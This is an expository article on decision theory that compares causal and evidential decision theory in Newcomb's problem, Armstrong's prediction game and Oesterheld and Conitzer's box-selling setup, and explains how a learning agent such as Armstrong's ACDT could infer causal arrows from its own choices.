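# Learned causal models and predictors that know the agent's action

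## Newcomb's problem, causal models and learning agents

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. An agent is offered a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent knows all this but doesn't know what the predictor forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb formulated the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 as a case in which two standard principles of rational choice conflict.

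A predictor here is anything whose output about an agent's choice matches that choice more often than chance. A perfect predictor always matches it, and a near-perfect one almost always does. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes predictors with no supernatural abilities, which sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and guess that each person will do what most people in that category did before. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts.

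Most of the debate concerns what an agent who already understands the set-up ought to do. A learning agent has to work out the set-up by acting, seeing what it gets, and revising its model of the world. Whether such an agent would ever discover that something predicts it, and whether it would then choose better, are separate questions.

### The two arguments

The payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
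|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so taking the transparent box as well pays $1,000 more, whichever forecast the predictor made. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, because one act does better than the other in every state of the world.

The argument for one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever act the agent chooses. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of the forecast then calculates:

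- one box: q × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

At q = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever q is above 0.5005, where the two are equal. This threshold is close to 0.5 because the million is so much larger than the thousand, but Neal notes that even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about what people would do. One-boxing still has the higher expected value at 0.6, though by a smaller margin than at 0.99.

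The calculation changes if the agent holds the forecast fixed. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box, and suppose p is the same whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, as in the worked example in Minding Our Way's *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p.

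These two calculations belong to two theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected result conditional on choosing it, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected result under an *intervention* that sets the act, so it recommends taking both boxes. Explaining this sense of "intervention" requires a causal graph.

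One-boxers point out that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can accept that someone who expects to face the problem would be wise to turn herself into a one-boxer beforehand, and still hold that the rational act is to take both boxes once they have been filled. This concession matters little for a person who meets the predictor once, without warning, but it matters more for an agent whose dispositions form over thousands of rounds.

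### The usual graph, and what an intervention does to it

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has four variables: the agent's decision procedure, its action, the prediction and the payoff. One arrow runs from the decision procedure to the action it produces. Another runs from the decision procedure to the prediction, because the predictor studied the agent beforehand and learned something about how it decides. The action and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff.

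In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws no arrow between the action and the prediction, because the prediction comes before the action and the agent does not know what was predicted. The two are still correlated because the agent's decision procedure is a common cause of both. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use much the same structure, with the agent's "predisposition" as the common cause. Not everyone accepts this structure, and an agent could also use a model with an arrow from its action to the prediction, whatever physical process produces the prediction.

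An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows from X to other variables. In Sjölander's formal version, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random term. Intervening on X deletes its equation and replaces X with x in the other equations.

The reason for cutting is easiest to see in the smoking lesion, a case that Sjölander considers relatively uncontroversial. A genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, so smokers will have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking is harmless. But forcing everyone to smoke would not give anyone the lesion. To find the effect of smoking, one has to ignore what smoking indicates about the smoker's genes, and deleting the arrow from lesion to smoking does this.

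The same operation in Newcomb's problem removes the link between the action and the prediction. Suppose half of all decision procedures one-box and half two-box, agents always follow their procedures, and the predictor identifies the procedure correctly 99% of the time. An agent that conditions on taking one box infers that it has a one-boxing procedure, so it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the million being there. If it conditions on taking both boxes, the probability is 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

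The intervention do(action = one box) removes the arrow from procedure to action, so the action no longer carries information about the procedure. The probability of the million stays at its average over the two kinds of procedure, 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and it is the same under do(action = both boxes). The expected values are now $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If nine in ten procedures were one-boxing, they would be $892,000 and $893,000. Changing the mix of procedures changes both values by the same amount, so the gap is always $1,000.

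If A is the action and U is the payoff, EDT maximises E[U | A = a] and CDT maximises E[U | do(A = a)]. The two theories therefore differ on whether the agent should treat its own choice as an ordinary event in the graph or as an intervention from outside it.

One can also intervene a step earlier, on the decision procedure, which leaves the causal arrow to the prediction in place. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population. Suppose the agents' models are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Then imposing CDT instead of EDT leaves people better off only if it raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the standard payoffs. So if the predictor is at all sensitive to how people decide, they end up poorer under CDT, although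 each of them reasons correctly about the effect of a single act.

### A model the agent has to learn

So far the agent has been given its graph and its probabilities, as is normal in the field. Sjölander quotes a paper by Levinstein and Soares in which the agent "comes equipped with" a credence function (its degrees of belief), and he objects that they do not explain how those beliefs relate to objective reality. *Causal decision theories*, an Alignment Forum article, contains a similar complaint that many academic discussions treat the agent's distribution over what would happen under each act as "heaven-sent".

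In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A Bayesian agent of this kind starts with a prior, which is a set of candidate environments with a probability on each, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that the strongest guarantees for such agents assume that the true environment is among the candidates. This assumption matters for an agent that faces a predictor, because if none of its candidates contains anything that responds to how the agent decides, updating cannot add one that does.

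EDT and CDT also require different data. MacDermott and colleagues explain that applying EDT only requires observing similar agents in the same problem and recording what they did and what they got. CDT requires the payoff under an intervention, which one could estimate with a randomised trial that assigns actions to similar agents. MacDermott and colleagues add that whoever assigns the actions must be outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. An agent that experiments on itself may be unable to meet that condition.

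Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the predictor's boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a note in the opaque box showed that the predictor, "Professor Laplace", had foreseen his choice. A learning agent would not need the notes, because the four payoffs in the table all differ. It could tell what the forecast was by counting its money after each round.

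Repetition does change the problem, though. In the standard version, as Neal describes it, only the money from a single episode counts, and participants have no motive to try to influence later forecasts. A learner has to play many rounds, and a far-sighted one might take one box now to earn a better forecast later, which would be rational even under CDT. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) normally excludes this in problems with a single situation by setting the agent's discount factor to zero, so that only the current round's reward matters to the agent. The two arguments then conflict again in every round.

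### Policies, exploration and ratifiability

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks actions in each situation. For example, "Take one box with probability 0.8" is a policy for Newcomb's problem. In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the predictor responds to the policy, not to the action the agent happens to draw from it. With the usual dollar amounts, the opaque box would then be full in 80% of rounds, whether the agent takes one box or both. They acknowledge that in most versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and that the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Nozick stipulated that a predictor that expects the agent to randomise leaves the opaque box empty. Neal finds that stipulation unmotivated. It would also disadvantage learning agents, because they often randomise on purpose.

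They do so to explore, which means taking actions, often at random, to learn something rather than because those actions look best. For example, an agent is exploring if it rates taking two boxes higher but still takes only one every twentieth round to check. Without some exploration, it would never see what the other choice pays.

A ratifiable policy chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and taking both then yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Always taking one box is not ratifiable because the predictor fills the opaque box, and the agent could then get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 by taking both. Bell and colleagues show that in their version of the problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, but always taking one box has the highest expected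 reward. With the standard payoffs and a perfect predictor, always taking both boxes earns a thousandth as much as always taking one.

An agent that starts without a causal graph and repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a near-perfect predictor might learn that its choices and the predictions are correlated, or it might settle on a model in which the prediction is independent of its choice. Will it learn the right model, and what evidence could it use, when its only experiments are its own actions and the predictor may foresee those too? Can a causal model represent a prediction made with knowledge of the action, when the usual graph lets the predictor know only how the agent decides?

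## Why an agent with a fixed causal model never learns that it is predictable

A CDT agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem still gets $1,000, and its defenders can blame the predictor for the empty opaque box. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a game in which a CDT agent keeps playing and losing even though it can leave at any time at no cost, which makes it harder to blame the predictor for the losses.

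In what Armstrong calls the "predictors exist" problem, the agent can say "zero", say "one" or leave in each round. If it says the number that the predictor forecast, it loses 1 and the game repeats. If the forecast was wrong, the agent gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no further gain or loss.

### Why playing always looks worth at least 1

Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor forecast "zero". A CDT agent keeps p the same whichever number it considers saying, so it values a single round as follows:

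- say "one": 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
- say "zero": 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p
- leave: 0

The values of the two numbers always add up to 2, so at least one of them is worth 1 or more. If p is 0.5, both are worth 1. If p is 0.9, saying "one" is worth 2.6. Further rounds cannot make playing look worse, because the agent could leave after a loss, so leaving is never the best choice for any value of p.

The true value of playing depends on the predictor's accuracy, q. Suppose q is the same in every round and the agent plays until it wins. It then loses q/(1 − q) rounds on average before the win that pays 3, so the whole game is worth 3 − q/(1 − q).

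| Predictor's accuracy | Average losses before a win | True value of playing until a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −96 |

Against a perfect predictor, the agent never wins and its loss grows without limit. An agent that assigns even odds to the forecast in every round values the game at 2, which would be correct if the predictor were tossing a coin.

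### What the losses can and cannot teach

The agent does get evidence, because it can work out every past forecast from its winnings. If it notices that 60% of the forecasts were "zero", it sets p to 0.6 and says "one", but the predictor foresaw this and has forecast "one". Evidence about how often each forecast occurs only changes p, and playing looks good at every p. The agent needs the probability that the forecast matches whatever it says, but its calculation doesn't include that probability.

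How serious this failure of learning is depends on which causal model the agent has fixed. Suppose its model contains no link between its action and the forecast. The agent always says the number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have forecast, so under its model each loss had a probability of at most one half, and a hundred losses in a row had a probability of about one in 10^30 or less. Any rival model that predicted the losses would soon displace this one if the agent had given the rival some initial probability. With only one model, the agent has to attribute the whole run to bad luck.

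Suppose the agent has the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, in which its decision procedure is a common cause of the action and the forecast. This agent can learn from its record that action and forecast nearly always match. But when it evaluates do(action = "zero"), the intervention cuts the link from the decision procedure to the action, so each forecast keeps the probability it had before the agent considered acting. The agent therefore keeps playing, as does the agent that believes in bad luck.

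Both agents can believe that the predictor accurately predicts other people. Another player's action is an ordinary event in the graph, so the agent can condition on it and expect the prediction to match. An agent with the common-cause graph can treat its own past and future choices the same way. It makes an exception only for its current choice, and someone who understands this can make money from the agent.

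### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. A box the buyer chooses therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It is worth $0.75 on average, so the seller expects to make $0.25 on each sale.

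A CDT buyer evaluates each box using the probabilities it holds before choosing. Let p1 and p2 be its probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p0 its probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. These probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, and the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. After paying, the buyer can take its own choice into account, and it then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

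The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box instead of $3. At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The CDT buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box it chooses is worth about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least somewhat predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit, and one online program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly.

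An additional offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it treats that purchase as it would treat anyone else's, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 to cancel. An agent that refused both offers would lose nothing. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

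Causal decision theorists can often defend an agent's change of mind. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it but would two-box afterwards, because by then it has lost its influence over the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction is already in place on both days. The only change is that Tuesday's purchase has become the agent's current choice. The buyer could avoid the $0.20 loss by following on Tuesday whatever plan looked best on Monday, since buying nothing is better than paying to opt out. But when the boxes are the only offer, the agent has no earlier plan to follow and still buys.

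### Why the agent doesn't toss a coin

The agent could stop losing to the predictor if it had a coin whose flips the predictor couldn't foresee. If it used the coin to choose its number in Armstrong's game, it would win half the time and earn 2 on average. In the two-box sale, it would make at least $0.50 on average.

CDT never gives an agent a positive reason to randomise. The value of tossing a coin between two acts is the average of their values, which cannot be higher than the larger of the two. When both acts look equally good, tossing a coin looks equally good too. A CDT agent may then randomise, but it may also break ties alphabetically, which would make it easy to predict.

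An agent that likes to randomise can still be exploited. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a CDT agent buys a box without randomising. They see no reason to think that detecting randomisation is harder than predicting a choice.

### An agent that notices what it is about to do

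Some readers of Armstrong's game objected that if the agent cannot learn that it is predictable, the fault lies in its model of the world rather than its decision theory, since a decision theory only chooses an act given a model. They also argued that a sensible CDT agent would notice itself leaning towards "zero", infer that the predictor had probably forecast "zero", and revise p before acting.

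Philosophers had already worked out a similar version of CDT using Death in Damascus, a case Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from very reliable predictions, and the man will die if the book names the city he is in. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, but if he expects to ride, the book probably names Aleppo and he would do better to stay.

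*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) follows the man's deliberation through these reversals. On an idea from Brian Skyrms, a deliberating agent becomes more inclined towards an act when that act looks better than what the agent currently expects to get. This change is new evidence about the prediction, so the agent evaluates its acts again.

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time and the man gives probability x to going to Aleppo. He then believes the book lists Aleppo with probability 0.01 + 0.98x. At x = 0.3 this is about 0.3, so Aleppo looks safer and x rises. At x = 0.8 it is about 0.79, so Damascus looks safer and x falls. The two cities look equally good only at x = 0.5, where he has no reason to change his mind. Large adjustments to x may make him swing back and forth at first, but Armendt notes that he will settle if they shrink over time.

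Defenders of this approach disagree about how much deliberation rationality requires. James Joyce argues that before acting, an agent must use all the information readily available to it, including information about its own inclinations. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium. Armendt thinks CDT gives correct advice at every stage, relative to the agent's beliefs at that stage, and that an agent may stop early if thinking takes too much time or effort. But all three accounts allow the man to just pick a city once he sees where his deliberation is heading.

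Armendt uses this to answer an objection from Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but most people who try to shoot someone have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. At first she thinks she probably won't shoot and so probably lacks the lesion, which means that under CDT she should shoot. Egan finds this irrational, because anyone who shoots will probably miss. Armendt replies that by the time Mary expects to shoot, she also expects to miss, and under CDT she should then refrain. Egan has combined advice based on her old beliefs with a decision she makes under new ones. Armendt's reply is a more careful version of the readers' objection to Armstrong.

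### What deliberation repairs

Deliberation does fix some bad estimates. *Death in Damascus*, an online article on decision theory, describes a man who thought there was only a 0.01% chance that he would suddenly travel to Aleppo. When Death speaks to him, he concludes that he will almost certainly die if he stays in Damascus. He flees to Aleppo and puts his chance of survival at 99.99%, though it is zero if Death is never wrong. He would be less confident if he took his own flight into account.

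But he would still be far too optimistic, because at equilibrium he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in either city. In the article, a bookmaker offers him a ticket as part of the same decision. It costs $1 and pays $11 if he lives. He values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it, although it is worthless.

Armstrong's game has the same structure. A deliberating agent settles at p = 0.5, where saying either number looks worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. Nothing in the calculation leads the agent to leave, because at every p it passes through on the way, one of the numbers looks better than leaving. Some of Armstrong's critics claimed instead that the agent would see that its reasoning is circular and walk away. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly find that, without a coin, none of the buyer's three options in the box game is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to take one box would prefer the other,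 and one who expects to take neither would think both are probably full.

Deliberation also doesn't change the result in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is already ratifiable. The agent correctly forecasts the prediction and receives $1,000.

### When the predictor foresees how the tie will break

The best defence of deliberational CDT is that the agent may not lose. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, argues that the buyer of the boxes should remain undecided between them. Something other than deliberation then has to settle the choice. If the seller can't predict the result, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent, which buys nothing.

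An earlier post on the same blog, *Dicing with death*, works through the possibilities for a variant of Death in Damascus by Arif Ahmed, in which the man can pay a small fee d to let a coin choose his city. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. The average results depend on what Death can foresee:

| Death foresees the coin | Death foresees how indecision ends | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
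| no | no | 5 | 5 − d |
| yes | no | 5 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 if undecided | 5 − d |
| yes | yes | 0 if undecided | 0 |

So CDT does better when Death cannot foresee how the man's indecision will end, but this doesn't help the agent that keeps losing Armstrong's game. If the predictor couldn't foresee how the agent's ties would break, the agent would win within two rounds on average. A hundred losses are therefore very strong evidence that the predictor can foresee how they break.

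*Dicing with death* argues that remaining undecided is no longer an equilibrium in that situation either, because a man who knows that Death foresees the outcome of his indecision can be certain of dying. Every act then looks better than staying undecided, but no act looks best once he has settled on it. Schwarz thinks that not buying a box is intuitively better than buying one, but he also takes seriously the view that norms of rationality don't apply here, so that no option is permissible and none is forbidden.

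*Dicing with death* suggests that one could add a rule for such cases, ranking the states the agent could settle into by the value it would expect once settled there. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, being settled on a number is worth −0.96 per round and being settled on leaving is worth 0, so the agent would leave Armstrong's game. But this rule is very close to how EDT values acts. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where CDT has a stable answer, but would reason much like an EDT agent where CDT has none. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, takes a more general approach, building on a theory of deliberation by Simon Huttegger that reconciles the recommendations of EDT and CDT.

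A stable choice can still lose money. Schwarz discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow in which the agent has taken one of three boxes, arranged in a cycle, and can pay $60 to swap it for the next. The predictor put $0 in the box it expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that and −$100 in the one before. An agent that expects to keep its box thinks the next one contains $100, so it prefers to swap. An agent that expects to swap thinks its present box contains −$100 and the next one $0, so it also prefers to swap. Swapping is therefore the only stable choice, and it loses $60 against a perfect predictor. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz replies, as causal decision theorists do about Newcomb's problem, that the set-up favours EDT agents because the predictor gives them better boxes. This may be a fair defence of CDT as a theory of rational choice, but the CDT agent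 still loses $60 each time.

### Is the fault in the model or in the decision rule?

Armstrong replied to his critics that a CDT agent has an accurate model of the world and then breaks it. The agent would do better with an inaccurate model in which its decision causally affects the prediction.

The box sale supports him. On Monday the buyer knows that the box it takes on Tuesday will contain money with probability 0.25, and it knows this again as soon as it has paid. Its model gives the wrong probability only while it is choosing, when it follows CDT and ignores the evidence its choice provides about the box's contents.

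One of the critics also argued that the trouble must come from modelling and not from choosing, because it remains when nothing is at stake. Suppose an agent knows that the predictor will foresee its answer, and is asked for the opposite of what it expects the predictor to forecast. Whatever its decision theory, it can't give a stable answer. Such an agent indeed can't settle on a value of p, but it doesn't need one in order to leave. An EDT agent only has to know the probability q that the forecast will match whatever it says. At q = 0.99, its expected payoff is −0.96 for either number, and it can learn q by counting its losses.

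The critics are right about an agent whose only model contains no link between its action and the forecast. That agent has a bad model, and no decision theory would help until the model changed. An EDT agent with the same model would also stay in the game, because conditioning on an act doesn't change the probability of a forecast that the model treats as independent of the act. With the common-cause graph, the EDT agent leaves and the CDT agent stays, although they agree about every fact in the predictor's record.

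Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a less drastic change to the decision rule than adopting EDT, which is to give the agent a range of probabilities and have it judge each act by the worst probability in the range. If p could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, saying either number in Armstrong's game has a worst case of −0.96, so the agent leaves. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by dominance. But a learner would have to keep the range wide. If it saw that half the forecasts were "zero" and narrowed its range to around 0.5, it would again value playing at about 1. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* also changes how the agent evaluates its acts, by combining CDT with a theory of rational aversion to risk.

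Armstrong's own remedy keeps the CDT rule and lets the agent revise its graph. If the graph has an arrow from the action to the prediction, an intervention on the action leaves that arrow in place. A CDT agent with this graph expects the forecast to match whichever number it says, values either number at 3 − 4q, and leaves whenever q is above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box if its graph had the same arrow. Whether a learning agent would come to accept such an arrow depends on which graphs it considers and on what it can learn about them from its own actions.

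## Learning which causal graph is true

In *ACDT* (2020), short for "(a)causal decision theory", Armstrong describes an agent that can learn from experience that it is predictable. The agent still follows the CDT rule, but it can add arrows in its causal graph from its own decision to other variables, and it keeps the ones that improve its predictions.

In an earlier proposal, *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should intervene on the output of its decision procedure rather than on its physical act, which leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem. To do this, the agent needs a graph of everything that depends on its decision procedure. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for their broader kind of dependence. They call finding one perhaps the largest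 open problem for their theory. Armstrong's agent only has to notice which variables change with its decisions, and doesn't need to represent its own decision procedure.

### The four steps

An ACDT agent makes a decision as follows.

1. It deletes the arrows into its decision, as a CDT agent does, but keeps any information it has gained from them.
2. It adds a possible arrow from its decision to every other variable in the graph.
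3. It works out which of the resulting graphs best fits its experience.
4. It chooses the act whose intervention has the best expected result in that graph.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent deletes the arrow from its decision procedure to its action and then considers adding one from its action to the prediction. Deleting first prevents loops, because once nothing points to the action, no chain of arrows from it can lead back to it, even if the agent adds an arrow from its action to its own decision procedure.

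The deletion also affects which graph the agent favors, because it removes the common cause that would normally explain why the agent's actions match the forecasts. The agent must then attribute the matches to an added arrow or to luck. For the same reason, an agent that relied on other people's statistics could draw an arrow from smoking to the genetic lesion, so the record has to come from choices the agent itself has varied.

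The number of candidate graphs doubles with each additional variable. A model with 20 variables besides the decision allows about a million combinations of added arrows, so an agent that spreads its initial belief evenly over them would give each a probability of about one in a million.

### How many matches the agent needs

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, varies its choices and compares two graphs, one with an arrow from its action to the prediction and one without. The action and prediction match 99% of the time if there is an arrow and half the time if there isn't. The agent starts with odds of one to a million in favour of the arrow. A match is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times as probable with the arrow as without it, so each match multiplies the odds by 1.98.

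Let w be the agent's probability that the arrow is real. If it is real, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, a difference of $979,000. If it isn't, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An agent that weighs the two graphs by their probabilities takes one box when 979,000w > 1,000(1 − w), or when w is above 1/980, about 0.001.

The agent can use the same beliefs in Armstrong's prediction game, where leaving is worth 0. Saying either number is worth −0.96 if the arrow exists, and 1 if it doesn't and both forecasts are equally likely. An agent that gives the arrow probability w therefore values a round at 1 − 1.96w and leaves when w is above 0.51.

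| Matches in a row | Probability of the arrow | Value of one-boxing minus two-boxing | Value of a round of Armstrong's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −$999 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | −$93 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.0018 | $794 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.46 | $451,000 | 0.10 |
| 21 | 0.63 | $616,000 | −0.23 |
| 30 | 0.999 | $978,000 | −0.96 |

After 11 matches the agent prefers one box, although it still thinks there is less than a 0.2% chance that the arrow is real. It needs ten more matches before it thinks the arrow is more likely real than not. It prefers one box this early because wrongly taking one box costs $1,000, while wrongly taking both costs $979,000 on average.

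An agent doesn't always start acting well so early. In Armstrong's game, the agent loses about as much playing against a good predictor as it would earn playing against a coin, so it keeps playing until it considers the arrow slightly more likely than not. By then it has lost 21 rounds. Armstrong expects it to learn the arrow "after a few rounds", which requires a higher prior probability for the arrow. At initial odds of one to ten, for example, it would leave after four losses.

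Armstrong describes the agent as working out which graph is correct and then maximising. Taken literally, this means the agent acts only on the graph it considers most likely, so it would keep preferring two boxes until the 21st match. If it averaged over the graphs instead, it would switch to one-boxing ten rounds earlier.

The number of rounds the agent needs depends heavily on its prior and on the predictor's accuracy. If the initial odds were a thousand times lower, the agent would need about ten more matches. A single mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.02, which takes about six matches to make up. If the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and the agent's second graph had that accuracy, an agent starting from odds of one to a million would need on average roughly 420 rounds to prefer one box and 690 to believe in the arrow. If the agent gave the arrow a probability of zero, no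 number of matches would raise it.

### What an ACDT agent does in other problems

Armstrong gives a verdict on each of several standard problems, assuming the agent has had enough experience to learn the relevant arrows.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | ACDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Armstrong's prediction game | keeps playing | leaves | leaves |
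| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays |
| XOR blackmail | doesn't pay | pays | doesn't pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin each get $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, so the number of matches needed is also the same.

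An ACDT agent that plays against an identical copy learns a causal arrow from its own choice to the copy's, and cooperates. Armstrong notes that the agent can't formalise the idea that the two are identical and only observes that they always choose alike. The agent learns this arrow only if both copies make the same exploratory choices, because their choices would often differ if they used separate random numbers while learning.

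Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift in return for money on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but is very good at telling whether the hitchhiker will pay. CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying once in town, so the driver foresees that they won't pay and leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares set the price at $1,000, the cost of dying at $1 million and the driver's accuracy at 99%. An agent disposed to pay loses $10,990 on average, while one disposed to refuse loses $990,000. According to Armstrong, an ACDT agent learns that its payment is linked to the driver's decision, so it pays.

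XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein, involves a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two conditions holds (hence "XOR"): she has termites, or she would pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would be excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't remove termites, and people who would refuse get them just as often as people who would pay.

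An ACDT agent has to consider an arrow from its decision to the termites as well as one to the letter. Armstrong expects it to learn eventually that only the arrow to the letter improves its predictions, and then to refuse. It may need more evidence than a CDT agent, which refuses from the start. He mentions a variant that would avoid this delay by adding arrows only to variables that affected the decision before the deletion, such as the letter and the agent's decision algorithm. He rejects it because a decision algorithm is a logical object that might not exist in physical reality, and he wants the agent to be able to use other models of the world.

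Counterfactual mugging comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin comes up tails, the agent only loses $100 by paying.

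Armstrong's agent refuses to pay after tails. He considers drawing an arrow from that decision to the predictor's behaviour after heads, but the agent knows that heads didn't happen. If such offers were common, the agent might notice that agents who pay after tails get rewarded after heads, and learn to pay. Armstrong finds this too much of a hack even for ACDT, and thinks it would be more natural to draw the arrows from the agent's policy or code than from a single decision.

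A commenter on Nesov's post imagined an opposite predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original one. Being willing to pay is then worthwhile only if fewer than about a third of the agent's encounters are with the opposite predictor. An agent with no experience of either has to guess the proportion, but a learner can find out which kind it meets.

### Can the agent change something it has already seen?

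Armstrong's verdicts on the last three problems depend on how the agent uses its observations. The hitchhiker in town has seen that the driver picked him up, and the blackmailer's victim has received the letter. With the new arrows, both facts causally depend on a decision the agent has not yet made.

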